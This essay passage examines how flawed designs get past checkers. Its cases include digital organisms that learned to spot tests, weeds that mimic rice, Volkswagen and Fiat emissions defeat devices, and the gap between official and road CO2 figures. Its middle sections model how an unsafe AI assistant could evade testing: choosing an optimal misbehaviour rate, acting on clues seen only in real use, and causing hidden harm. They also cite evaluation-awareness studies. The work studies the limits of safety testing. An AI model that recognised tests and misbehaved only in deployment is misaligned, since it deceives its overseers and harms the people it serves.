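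Wicky and colleagues chose 150 high-scoring designs and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein. None of the few that were even slightly soluble had both the intended number of copies in its assembly and the expected internal structure. The team suspected that the search had over-fitted and produced adversarial sequences, whose structures the network predicts confidently but whose physical properties are unrealistic. A second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, gave no confident prediction for most of the sequences, which supported this suspicion.

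The team then kept the shapes of the designs and replaced their sequences using ProteinMPNN, a network trained on known protein structures to propose amino acid sequences for a given shape. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, describes the network. ProteinMPNN proposed 24 to 48 sequences for each shape, and the team used AlphaFold2 only to check them.

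Of 96 new designs, 71 were produced in large amounts, and the median yield of soluble protein rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture. Size measurements were consistent with the intended assembly for 50 of them, and a stricter test confirmed at least 21. The team also solved crystal structures for seven designs, and all closely matched the predicted shapes. The search had therefore found shapes that real proteins could adopt, but had paired them with sequences that failed.

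Wicky and colleagues point out that dozens of evaluations leave much less room for over-fitting than hundreds. We would expect that from any search, but the experiment changed two things at once. The new sequences went through fewer evaluations, and they came from a network that had learned what real proteins look like, so we can't tell from the size of the improvement how much each change contributed.

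Later work still uses structure predictors in design, often with other tools to write or judge the sequences. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* describes a pipeline that combines another AlphaFold2-guided search with a sequence-design stage. The review *AlphaFold two years on* reports that, in a project to find proteins that bind to a chosen target, using AlphaFold to filter designs from another method raised the success rate between eightfold and 30-fold. This kind of predictor can be very good at rejecting bad candidates that nobody has optimised against it, even though it can mislead a long search for the highest score.

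### Selection can build test recognition

In all these cases, the design did the same thing wherever it ran, but Charles Ofria of Michigan State University came across digital organisms that behaved differently when tested. These are small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, with occasional mutations, and compete for space. Organisms that perform certain tasks on their inputs run faster, and so replicate faster.

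Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without improvements in replication speed complicating the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This should have kept the population's replication rate constant.

The replication rate stayed constant for a while and then rose. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, while the inputs in the main population varied. Some of the evolved organisms stopped replicating when they received the test inputs, so they looked harmless in the test, but they replicated faster than their ancestors in the main population.

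In the second round, Ofria drew the test environment's inputs at random in the same way as the main population's, so no particular input marked a test. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms had evolved to perform the useful tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half of the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow during its test. If it passed, it went back to the population, where the task could speed up its replication.

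Ofria solved the problem in the third round by tracking replication rates along lines of descent in the live population, instead of in a separate test, and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer pass by replicating slowly in the test and quickly in the population.

The account comes from Ofria's recollection, as collected by Lehman and colleagues, and gives no figures for how quickly each evasion appeared. Fast replicators spread through the population, but the test removed any mutant that replicated fast while being tested. A mutation that slowed replication in response to the test inputs let an organism survive the test and still replicate fast the rest of the time. This required only some response to inputs that were present in every test.

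The second round also complicates the distinction between the two kinds of design. The random organisms could not recognise the test because its inputs looked like any others. They followed the same rule everywhere and needed luck to pass a single trial. If the system had tested such an organism ten times independently and deleted it after any fast result, its chance of survival would have been about one in a thousand. Repeating the test would not have helped in the first round, because those organisms stopped for the test inputs every time.

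### Weeds that passed as rice

Human inspectors can drive the same process, as they did with the crop-like weeds mentioned earlier. Biologists call the result Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov.

Resemblance alone would be weak evidence for this history, since plants growing in the same flooded fields might come to look alike for other reasons. *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2019) looks for evidence in the genome of barnyard grass, a serious weed of rice fields. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, the study showed that the grass benefited from human cultivation, including continuous hand weeding, as it spread from the Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, explains that rice farmers could easily spot and remove any weed that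 stood out. Another, Longjiang Fan, calls the process "unintentional selection similar to domestication" in Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019).

Some weeds have come to resemble a crop partly by crossing with it. *Genomic divergence during feralization reveals both conserved and distinct mechanisms* examined the genomes of Japanese weedy rice, a relative of cultivated rice that invades the same fields. Some strains had crossed with cultivated rice and gained genes for shorter stems, which make them harder to tell from the crop.

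Unlike Ofria's first organisms, these weeds don't respond to being inspected. They look like rice all season, so in the terms used here they are error-fitted, with the farmer's eye as the checker. Farmers only pulled each plant or left it, but over many generations that was enough to produce the resemblance without detailed scores.

### The conditions selection depends on

Selection can act only on differences that affect which candidates survive. Test recognition requires the test to differ from ordinary use in a way that a design can detect. Ofria's fixed inputs created such a difference, and randomising them removed it. Error-fitting doesn't require a detectable difference, but candidates must vary in how much they gain from the simulator's error. If the error adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same and the search can't favour designs that exploit the error.

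The checker must also score many candidates, because selection cannot act on a single submission. Its error has to last long enough for successive rounds to favour the same trait. The twitching swimmers could improve because fast twitching gave them free energy in every generation. If the error had changed direction at random each generation, a twitch that helped a parent would often have hurt its offspring.

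The third condition is that each change leading to the bad design raises the score by itself. Suppose the design requires three particular changes, and each turns up once in 100 tries. If each change raises the score, a search can keep the first while it looks for the second, and it will have all three after about 300 tries. If the score rises only when all three are present, selection does not favor keeping any of them along the way, so all three must turn up together, which happens about once in a million tries.

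The walking creatures could evolve in small steps, because a slightly taller body falls slightly faster. Weeds could too, because a plant that looks a little more like rice escapes a little more often. Feldt's brake may hardly have needed intermediate steps, since near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, and a random program can easily make the mistake of braking too hard. Selection is much less likely to find a flaw with many parts that are useless separately. If the flaw requires six such changes instead of three, the number of tries rises from a million to a trillion. An engineer who understood the checker could make all six in one afternoon, because the unfinished versions wouldn't have to score well.

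## How a designer that models the checker gets a design through

An engineer who wants a bad brake to pass Feldt's simulator starts by predicting what the simulator will measure and how it will score the results. The engineer also needs to know of some point where the simulator's results differ from what happens on the runway, such as the overflow that records an enormous force as zero. This knowledge might come from documents, from inspecting the simulator or from experience with similar ones. The engineer then chooses a brake whose faults all occur at that point, so the simulator doesn't penalize faults that will cause damage on the runway.

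The engineer can do this without a trial run, by comparing possible brakes on paper, discarding any that the simulator would catch, and submitting one. In the last example, blind selection needed about a trillion tries to find a flaw made of six changes that are useless separately. Suppose the engineer's plan depends on six separate facts about the simulator, with a 90% chance of being right about each. A single submission then passes 53% of the time. However, the engineer can exploit only errors they know about or guess correctly, while blind selection can favor designs that exploit errors nobody has noticed.

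Kovařík and colleagues list three things an AI system needs before it can strategically undermine a test: objectives its makers would not want, the ability to reason strategically, and situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances. They divide situational awareness into knowing how testing and use work in general and recognising whether a particular input is a test. A designer that submits a brake needs only the general knowledge, because the designer is absent when the brake runs. Only a test-recognising brake has to distinguish a test from a real landing without the designer's help.

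### A game between an evaluator and a strategic system

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to study how much testing can reveal about a system whose behaviour takes the tests into account. A company builds an AI coding assistant that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The company runs 1,000 tests and rejects the assistant if it sees any insecure code. Otherwise it releases the assistant, and people use it 10,000 times. A safe assistant always writes secure code. An unsafe one gains from writing insecure code in real use but not in a test, and it gains nothing if the company rejects it.

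The game also applies to a designer who submits a product, if the designer chooses how the product will behave and the product then behaves that way. For example, a designer's brake might go through 1,000 simulated landings and, if it passes, 10,000 real ones.

The earlier calculation, in which a clean record leaves less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that the assistant is unsafe, assumes that an unsafe assistant fails 1% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an unsafe assistant would pass all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, and a clean record would leave a 27% chance that it is unsafe. The company doesn't know the actual failure rate, which a strategic system can choose.

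If the system always detects when it is being tested, the tests can show what it is able to do, but not how it will behave in use. An assistant that passes can write secure code, and a brake that passes in a sound simulator can stop an aircraft when its program makes it do so.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem about the tests Google DeepMind used to argue that one of its models was incapable of scheming. According to the review, passing one of these tests shows only that, on that occasion, the model didn't act on an understanding of its situation. The review adds that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure rates of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by testing alone. Even with independent failures and no strategic behavior, it would take about three billion tests without a failure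 to support that figure with 95% confidence.

### When tests look exactly like real use

Now suppose the company makes its tests indistinguishable from real use, and the assistant can't remember earlier inputs. The assistant can only choose a single probability p of writing insecure code, which applies to every input. If each insecure output in real use is worth one point and each secure output is worth nothing, its expected score with N tests is

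(1 − p)ᴺ × p × 10,000.

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the rest is the average number of insecure outputs after release. A higher p increases the damage after release but makes release less likely. The score is highest when 1 − p = Np, or p = 1/(N + 1), so with 1,000 tests the best rate is 1 in 1,001. The table compares rates near this value and far from it.

| Rate of insecure code | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Average insecure outputs if released | Average including rejections |
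|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 50 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

At the best rate, the unsafe assistant passes 37% of the time and then produces an average of 10 insecure outputs. The equivalent brake design would fail at random in about one landing in a thousand.

If the company runs 10,000 tests instead, the assistant's best rate of misbehavior falls to 1 in 10,001, and the average number of insecure outputs after release falls from 10 to 1. But its chance of passing remains 37%. The extra tests reduce the damage without catching any more unsafe assistants, because the assistant responds by misbehaving less often.

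This result depends on good behaviour in real use being worth exactly nothing to the assistant. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a similar game in which it can also have a cost or a benefit. Let u be the value of a secure output, when an insecure one is worth 1. The best rate of misbehaviour is then

p = 1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With 1,000 tests, an assistant that values a secure output at even a thousandth of an insecure one does best by never misbehaving. If a secure output instead costs it a hundredth of a point, it has to misbehave about once in every 101 uses just to make release worthwhile. It then passes 1,000 tests only about once in 57,000 attempts.

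Chen and colleagues say testing has a screening effect when it catches an unsafe system and a disciplining effect when it makes the system behave better. Testing can easily discipline a brake maker who would gladly sabotage some landings but also earns money from every working brake. A saboteur who would rather sell nothing than supply a brake that usually works is easy to screen out. Testing can therefore help a lot against some designers who understand it perfectly, as long as their products can't detect whether they are being tested or in real use.

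With one test, the formula p = 1/(N + 1) gives a rate of one half, the same rate that Lehman and colleagues use to illustrate how Ofria's randomising organisms could pass their test. This match doesn't show that the formula describes the organisms, because Lehman and colleagues don't report how often the organisms performed the tasks, and the organisms' chances of reproducing need not match the payoffs in the game.

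*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) discusses a puzzle with the same arithmetic, about an absent-minded driver. The driver wants to turn off at the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first. The best they can do is turn off with probability one half at every exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Driving past the first exit corresponds to passing the test, and turning off at the second corresponds to misbehaving in use.

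### Products that remember

A driver who could count exits would have no reason to toss a coin. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) states more generally that a single decision-maker who forgets nothing never strictly needs to randomise. An assistant that counted its inputs could behave well for the first 1,000 and misbehave after that. In HP's printers, a delay of several months was enough. To keep the game's assumptions true, the company would have to reset the assistant before every real use as well as before every test, which is feasible for some software but difficult for a machine that wears or contains a clock.

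Chen and colleagues suggest another defence against a system that remembers, keeping the number of tests secret and random. In their version of the game, the system is put to real use only once. Suppose the evaluator draws a number of tests between 0 and 1,000, with every number equally likely, and the system prefers to misbehave in real use. Its best plan is to misbehave on the first input, which succeeds only if the evaluator drew zero, a 1 in 1,001 chance.

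An evaluator who draws zero has to release the system without testing it, and most evaluators would go back on the plan at that point. Chen and colleagues prove that if the evaluator can't commit to the draw in advance, and the system remembers everything, the evaluator does no better by testing than by relying on what they already believed.

### Clues that appear only in real use

A system may only sometimes be able to tell whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues describe, and Chen and colleagues solve, a version of the game in which each input either reveals for certain whether it is a test or reveals nothing. The assistant has no memory, so it can react only to the current input.

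Suppose the assistant can never tell that an input is a test, but a few real inputs contain a clue that could not appear in a test. The assistant can safely misbehave whenever it sees the clue. If it also misbehaves without the clue, it gains a little more but risks rejection, which would leave it with nothing. When good behaviour is worth nothing to the assistant, the solution of Chen and colleagues implies that it should never misbehave without the clue once the clue appears in at least 1 in N + 1 real uses.

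With 1,000 tests, that threshold is 1 in 1,001. An assistant at the threshold passes every time and then writes about 10 insecure outputs in 10,000 uses. An assistant without clues does the same amount of damage if it passes, but the company's tests catch it 63% of the time. Adding more tests doesn't help, because that lowers the threshold, and an assistant that was already above it still passes every test.

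Clues that appear only in tests are much less damaging. If the assistant recognises half of the 1,000 tests, it behaves well in those and misbehaves on about 1 in 500 of the inputs it doesn't recognise as tests. Its chance of passing is still 37%, but the average number of insecure outputs after release rises from 10 to 20, because the company has in effect run 500 tests instead of 1,000.

For a physical product, a clue can be any condition the tests leave out. Feldt's 10,000 test landings had no wind, so a brake that failed only in a crosswind would have passed all of them, and another million landings without wind would not have revealed the fault.

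*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the similar example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, but which is driven in snow on nearly every trip. If one randomly chosen test in 100,000 includes snow, a tester needs about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Testers can test snow directly, but only if they think of it. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a design's unsafe behaviour can depend on a signal that no tester could feasibly produce.

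Adding the missing condition to the simulator may only make the fault depend on another condition that the simulator lacks. If Feldt had added wind, a designer who heard about it could have made the fault depend on a worn hook instead. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that wider test coverage can have this effect on AI systems, so that the bad behaviour depends on whatever still distinguishes a test from real use.

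More testing helps when the tests cover everything that could set off a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for stopping once an upper estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure falls below a chosen limit. The method controls the risk of stopping too soon and can allow for known differences between the test tasks and the real ones. But a failure that depends on a condition missing from every test won't appear in the results.

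Chen and colleagues have a result of this kind for strategic systems. They assume that the system dislikes behaving well in use, and that every clue it might see in use has at least a minimum chance of appearing in each test. With enough tests, the evaluator then almost always catches an unsafe system, even if most of the clues are fairly reliable, because a system that acts on a clue risks doing so during a test.

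Current AI systems can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models judged which of the two a transcript came from. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the clues are hard to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous behaviours can occur only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models, so a model given such a task has reason to suspect a test.

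A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often a model remarks that it is being tested, but warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

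### Harm that the evaluator can't recognise

In the game so far, the company recognises any insecure code it sees. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, "pretend", in which the assistant does some harm in a way that looks exactly like good behaviour to the evaluator. Pretending is worth less to an unsafe assistant than open misbehaviour but more than behaving well, so it never has a reason to write properly secure code.

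In the earlier formula, u can stand for the value of this hidden harm. With 1,000 tests, an assistant that values a hidden flaw at a thousandth of an obvious one does best by never producing an obvious flaw. It passes every test and puts a hidden flaw in all 10,000 outputs. Adding tests makes obvious flaws even less attractive to the assistant but does nothing about hidden ones. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating the version of the formula without hidden harm as proof that a large enough test set can make the damage as small as we like.

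The brake that exploits the overflow is one such design. Its designer doesn't have to hide the brake and the tests from each other, and loses nothing by using the hidden fault, because the fault does its full damage on every real landing.

A harmful output can also pass as an honest mistake. Safe systems make mistakes too, so a real company may have to tolerate a few failures. Suppose it accepts up to 10 in 1,000 tests, and the assistant again can't tell tests from real use and gains nothing from good behaviour. The assistant's best rate of misbehaviour rises to about 0.8%. At that rate it passes roughly four times in five, and when it passes it produces about 80 insecure outputs, compared with 10 under the stricter rule.

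### Where a submitted product differs from an AI under test

In the game, the assistant both chooses its behaviour and carries it out. A brake can only follow the rule its designer chose before submitting it, whereas an AI system that reasons afresh about each input might abandon a plan that looked best in advance.

In the version with one test and one real use, the best plan is to misbehave half the time. An assistant following this plan always faces the test but reaches real use only half the time. On one common way of forming beliefs in such cases, it should therefore think it has a two-thirds chance of being in the test. If it behaves well now, it gains only if this is the test and it later misbehaves in real use, which has a probability of ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. If it misbehaves now, it gains only if this is real use, which also has a probability of ⅓, so it has no reason to depart from the plan.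 Chen and colleagues note that other ways of forming beliefs and weighing choices can lead a system to change its mind, and they assume a system that doesn't. The game's figures therefore apply more directly to a brake with a fixed rule than to an AI system that thinks during the test.

A fixed rule also gives the evaluator an advantage. If the evaluator adds a new kind of test after receiving the brake, the designer can no longer adapt the design to it. But an AI system might notice the new test and work out how to pass it.

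On the other hand, a rejected assistant gets no second attempt, while a designer whose brake is rejected can often submit another. At the best rate for a single attempt, a designer with three independent attempts gets a harmful brake through 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't model repeated attempts, but they say an unsafe system might be less disciplined if it expected a successor with similar aims to get another chance. For the same reason, a designer who can resubmit may be willing to build a brake that fails more often.

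## Car emissions tests, where both routes were taken

A new car model must pass an emissions test on a chassis dynamometer before it goes on sale in Europe or the United States. This rig holds the car in place while its driven wheels turn on rollers that provide roughly the same resistance as the road and air. A driver follows a fixed second-by-second speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. The rig is a physical simulator, and the checker consists of the rig, the instruments and the legal limits.

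One American profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.77 kilometres and imitates a city trip with frequent stops. Regulators standardise and publish both the speeds and the laboratory conditions so that any independent laboratory can repeat the test. But Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *How They Did It* that a manufacturer that knows the exact conditions can build a car that behaves differently when they occur.

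### Diesel software that recognised the test

Contag and colleagues studied the engine control units in diesel cars from Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler. An engine control unit is a small computer that controls when fuel is injected, among other things. Bosch, a German parts supplier, made the units for both companies. In the Volkswagen version, one block of software checked whether the car could be undergoing an emissions test. The result is called the "acoustic condition" in the documentation, and it was first used to adjust fuel injection.

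The software began almost every drive in its test setting, because it required only that the air pressure and the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures be within very wide limits when the engine started. It then compared the distance the car had covered over time with stored upper and lower limits for each of several test cycles. A car that has gone 40 kilometres in half an hour, for example, cannot be running the FTP-75 cycle. Once the car had gone outside each cycle's limits at least once, the software switched to its road setting for the rest of the drive.

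Because the software started in the test setting, its mistakes were harmless to Volkswagen. If it mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car ran cleanly for longer than necessary, whereas mistaking a test for an ordinary drive would have made the car fail in the laboratory. General Motors had used a cruder version of the same idea in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories then tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine computer was programmed to assume that no test was under way whenever the air conditioning was on. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

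Volkswagen's version became more elaborate over time. Bosch's documents show five pairs of distance limits in May 2007 and seven in early 2009, and some Passat software from December 2014 had ten. Three of those ten were loose, and one was loose enough to fit ten different official test cycles, so many ordinary drives might have stayed within it. For these three, the software also ruled out a test if the steering wheel was more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

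In the road setting, the software could change the fuel injection and recirculate less exhaust into the engine. Recirculating exhaust greatly reduces nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but Volkswagen had to meet a standard of 120,000. With some of the controls off, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

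The software in the Fiat 500X relied on little more than a timer. The car has a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides and fills up within five minutes, after which the engine has to burn extra fuel for a few seconds to clean it. Bosch's documentation describes two sets of rules for this cleaning, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The first set could start a cleaning only until 1,600 seconds had passed since the engine started or the car had used 1.3 litres of fuel, whichever came first. After that, the second set applied and cleaned the catalyst less often. The European test of the time lasted 1,180 seconds, so it ended before the 1,600-second limit.

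In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may be literally true of a timer, which runs the same way on every drive, so a short trip to the shops would have been about as clean as the test. But the labels in the documentation strongly suggest that whoever wrote the rules had a test in mind.

Contag and colleagues found "strong evidence" that Bosch created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled them. Bosch's name is on the documents describing the code, and the researchers found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the software in the unit. Each carmaker adapted the software to a car model by setting constants, including the distance limits and the 1,600 seconds. The documents came from websites for people who modify their cars, so the researchers could not be certain they were authentic, though they checked key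 parts against the software. If the researchers are right, two companies together acted as the modelling designer in each case, with Bosch building the means of recognising a test and the carmaker switching it on.

### From the road to the firmware

These cars were clean on the laboratory rollers, so a regulator could have repeated the official test for years without finding anything. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed, although both passed in the laboratory. California's regulator began to investigate, and on 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of evading its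 tests.

The Passat software with the steering check dates from 3 December 2014, when the Californian investigation had already begun. The test recognition was therefore still being refined while regulators were asking why the cars polluted so much on the road. The date doesn't prove that the investigation prompted the change, since the work may have started earlier.

The road measurements showed that something was wrong but not what caused it. To find the cause, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches firmware, the software stored in the control unit, for pairs of curves that set upper and lower limits on distance travelled over time. They collected 963 firmware images from the Volkswagen group and successfully analysed 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926). The program found a potential defeat device in 406 images, and in 333 of those at least one pair of curves was active.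 The researchers confirmed that the acoustic condition affected the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images. The program took less than two minutes per image on average.

These are counts of software versions, not cars, so they don't mean that 44% of the group's diesels cheated. Some images from as late as October 2016 still contained limits that matched the European test, though other settings may have disabled them. The search also depended on knowing what to look for. It would have missed Fiat's timer, which the researchers found by reading the documentation and the firmware by hand.

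### Testing a car when nobody can read its software

Regulators often have only the car to examine. *Catching defeat devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019), published by the ICCT, sets out a seven-step method for finding a defeat device by driving the car. In the first three steps, testers choose a car, confirm that it pollutes more on the road than in the laboratory and is working properly, and fit it with sensors. In the fourth and fifth, they test it in depth on the road and on laboratory rollers, changing conditions such as the temperature, the speed profile or whether the engine starts warm. In the sixth, they bring the results together, and in the seventh they present them to the manufacturer and repeat tests where necessary.

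The method compares a car's emissions inside and outside the official test conditions. If they stay low outside those conditions, there is little reason for suspicion. If they rise, the car may have a defeat device, and if they then stay high after the official conditions return, suspicion is strong. A car with high emissions under every condition is probably faulty. Volkswagen's software would have produced the strongly suspicious pattern because, once the car had left the distance limits, the software did not return to the test setting during the same drive.

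The ICCT tried the method on two diesel versions of the Mercedes C-Class, the C200 and the C180. The C200 passed the official laboratory test with a 15% margin. On a demanding road trip, the C200 emitted 6.5 times the laboratory limit and the C180 emitted 8.3 times. Four runs of the C200 over a single route gave results between 2.6 and 7.3 times the limit. The testers then drove the same lap of a closed track 14 times. Emissions rose once the engine had warmed up. From the tenth lap, the car injected less of the fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, although the engine was producing about as much nitrogen oxide as before and the driving had hardly changed.

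That last result is hard to explain by traffic or weather. There could still be a legitimate reason for it, because emission controls sometimes have to switch off to protect the engine, and only the manufacturer can say why it chose a particular threshold. Bernard and colleagues therefore end by proposing a discussion with the manufacturer, without judging whether the reason is legitimate.

### The carbon dioxide gap

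The laboratory test also produces a car's official carbon dioxide figure, which follows directly from how much fuel the car burns. *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017) compared official figures with fuel records for about 1.1 million European cars from 14 sources, including company fleets, magazines and websites where drivers log their fuel. On average, cars new in 2001 emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and cars new in 2016 emitted 42% more.

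Over the same years, the official average for new cars fell 31%, from 170 to 118 grams per kilometre. Adding the gap to both figures gives about 185 and 168 grams, a fall of about 10%, so roughly two thirds of the official reduction did not happen on the road.

One of three contributing causes was that the rules gave carmakers some flexibility in how they prepared for the test. Under the old European procedure, the carmaker in effect supplied part of the simulator, because it provided the figures for air and rolling resistance that the laboratory set on the rollers. It could measure them with a lightly equipped car, favourable tyres and a smooth track, and any reduction in these figures lowered the official result.

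Some technologies also save more fuel in the test than on most roads. A stop-start system switches the engine off when the car is stationary, which it was for nearly a quarter of the old test. On a motorway commute the system saves almost nothing. In this respect the car is an error-fitted design, because the test exaggerates how often the system helps.

The remaining causes lie outside the carmaker's control. Drivers use air conditioning, which was off during the old test, and traffic and driving speeds change over the years. These factors change gradually, whereas Tietge and colleagues report that the gap for an individual model tended to jump when the manufacturer redesigned it.

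Better evidence came when Europe replaced the old test with a new one between 2017 and 2020. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) used records from German drivers to compare the two. For cars new in 2018, the gap between real-world and official CO2 values was 32.7% under the old test and 7.7% under the new one. Drivers and traffic can hardly explain a 25-percentage-point difference within a single year, so most of the old gap must have come from the test and how carmakers used it. The comparison can't separate the effect of permitted flexibilities from that of test-friendly technologies, because the new test both tightened the rules and changed the speed profile.

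### Why the gap was only partly blind

Everyone involved knew about the checker, which here was the emissions test, and the test's speed profile was public. An engineer who chose special tyres for the test car did so because of how the test worked, and was therefore a designer who modelled the checker.

But much of the gap could have arisen without that knowledge. Suppose a carmaker can afford one of two fuel-saving devices. The first saves six grams per kilometre in the test and two on the road, and the second saves four in both. A manager who has to meet an official target and sees only test results will choose the first. Nobody has to know that it saves less on the road or intend to deceive anyone. If the company makes a hundred such choices over several generations of a model, the model will accumulate technologies that suit the test, just as Sims's creatures evolved habits that suited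 the simulator's arithmetic.

This process had plenty of time to work on the old test, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. The pressure also increased in 2009, when the European Union adopted binding targets for each manufacturer's average official emissions, with penalties for missing them. Official figures had been falling by about 1% a year and then fell by about 3% a year. In the German drivers' records, the average gap grew by 17 percentage points in the ten years to 2011 and by another 14 in the next five. The timing fits Goodhart's law, although the targets also led manufacturers to introduce new technology that might have widened the gap anyway.

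### What happened under the new test

The gap began to grow again almost at once. Dornoff and colleagues found that it rose from 7.7% for cars new in 2018 to 14.1% for those new in 2022. The carmakers' association ACEA objected that driver-reported data are not fully representative, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*.

Since 2021, new cars in the European Union have had to carry meters that record their fuel use, which makes it possible to test that objection. The ICCT's latest report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), analysed readings from about eight million cars. Among conventional cars and ordinary hybrids, the gap was 18% for those new in 2021 and 19% for those new in 2023. The drivers' records gave only 11% to 12% for the same years, so if they were unrepresentative, they understated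 the gap. A likely reason is that they cover mostly private cars, while company cars usually have larger gaps.

The same report also recalculated the drivers' records with different conversion factors and rules for excluding odd values. On this basis, the gap rose from about 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2023 and levelled off in 2024. That is still an increase of half in five years, but a smaller one than the 14.1% figure suggested.

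The gap between road and official emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on an engine. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids new in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figures, and those new in 2023 emitted 401% more, or about five times the official amount. T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, reported in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* (2026) that those new in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the test.

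Here the main fault is in the rule that turns measurements into a score. The rule uses an assumed share of distance driven on battery power, which rises with the car's electric range. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. If the assumed share is 80%, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner actually drives only 20% of the distance on battery power, the car emits 120 grams, four times as much. A bigger battery might raise the assumed share to 85% and cut the official figure to 22.5 grams. Unless the owner also charges more often, the car still emits 120 grams, more than five times the official figure.

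*Can Plug-in Hybrids Deliver the Promised CO2 Reductions?* (2026) interprets the widening gap as a sign that carmakers have optimised for the test faster than they have improved their cars. But the arithmetic above would produce the same pattern even if carmakers had fitted larger batteries only because buyers wanted more range. The European Union plans to adjust the assumed share in 2027. It is also considering using the meters' readings from 2030 to correct each manufacturer's results, so that understated laboratory emissions would no longer help a manufacturer meet the target.

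### Comparing the two cases

The diesel software could multiply a car's pollution by 40, while the average carbon dioxide gap for conventional cars never reached 50%. But Volkswagen's scheme covered about a dozen models over at least six years, and the gap affected nearly every manufacturer for two decades. The total harm is hard to compare, because carbon dioxide warms the climate and nitrogen oxides damage the lungs of people near the road. Tietge and colleagues estimated that the gap cost an average driver about 400 euros a year in extra fuel.

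A diesel car went from clean to dirty as soon as the software changed its setting, and a carmaker could enable that by filling in some constants. The carbon dioxide gap grew gradually, by about two percentage points a year under the old test, as new models replaced old ones.

The speed affected how easily anyone could trace the cause. Investigators could point to a particular block of code in the diesel firmware, with a date, a copyright notice and curves that followed the official cycles. The 42% has no equivalent, because it is an average over thousands of decisions about tyres, gearboxes and test cars, most of which probably also had a respectable engineering reason.

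The law treated the two routes very differently, at least in the United States. American rules define a defeat device as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing damage or an accident. Many of the practices behind the carbon dioxide gap were legal because the test procedure allowed them.

In Europe the line was less clear, even for diesels. Bernard and colleagues write that most, if not all, diesel carmakers there used some kind of defeat device, and that authorities rarely questioned the claim that an engine needed protection. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that excuse, ruling that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging does not justify such a device.

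Road measurements exposed both problems but required very different amounts of data. One instrumented car is enough to reveal emissions many times over the limit. Different drivers can produce a gap of 20% or 40% in the same model, so the ICCT needed records from many thousands of cars to show that the average was changing.

The new European test cycle cut the carbon dioxide gap by three quarters, because cars built to suit the old cycle gained less under the new one. But it might have done little against the diesel software, because the loosest pair of distance limits in the Passat firmware already fitted the new cycle. That firmware dates from December 2014, almost three years before any European car had to pass the new test.

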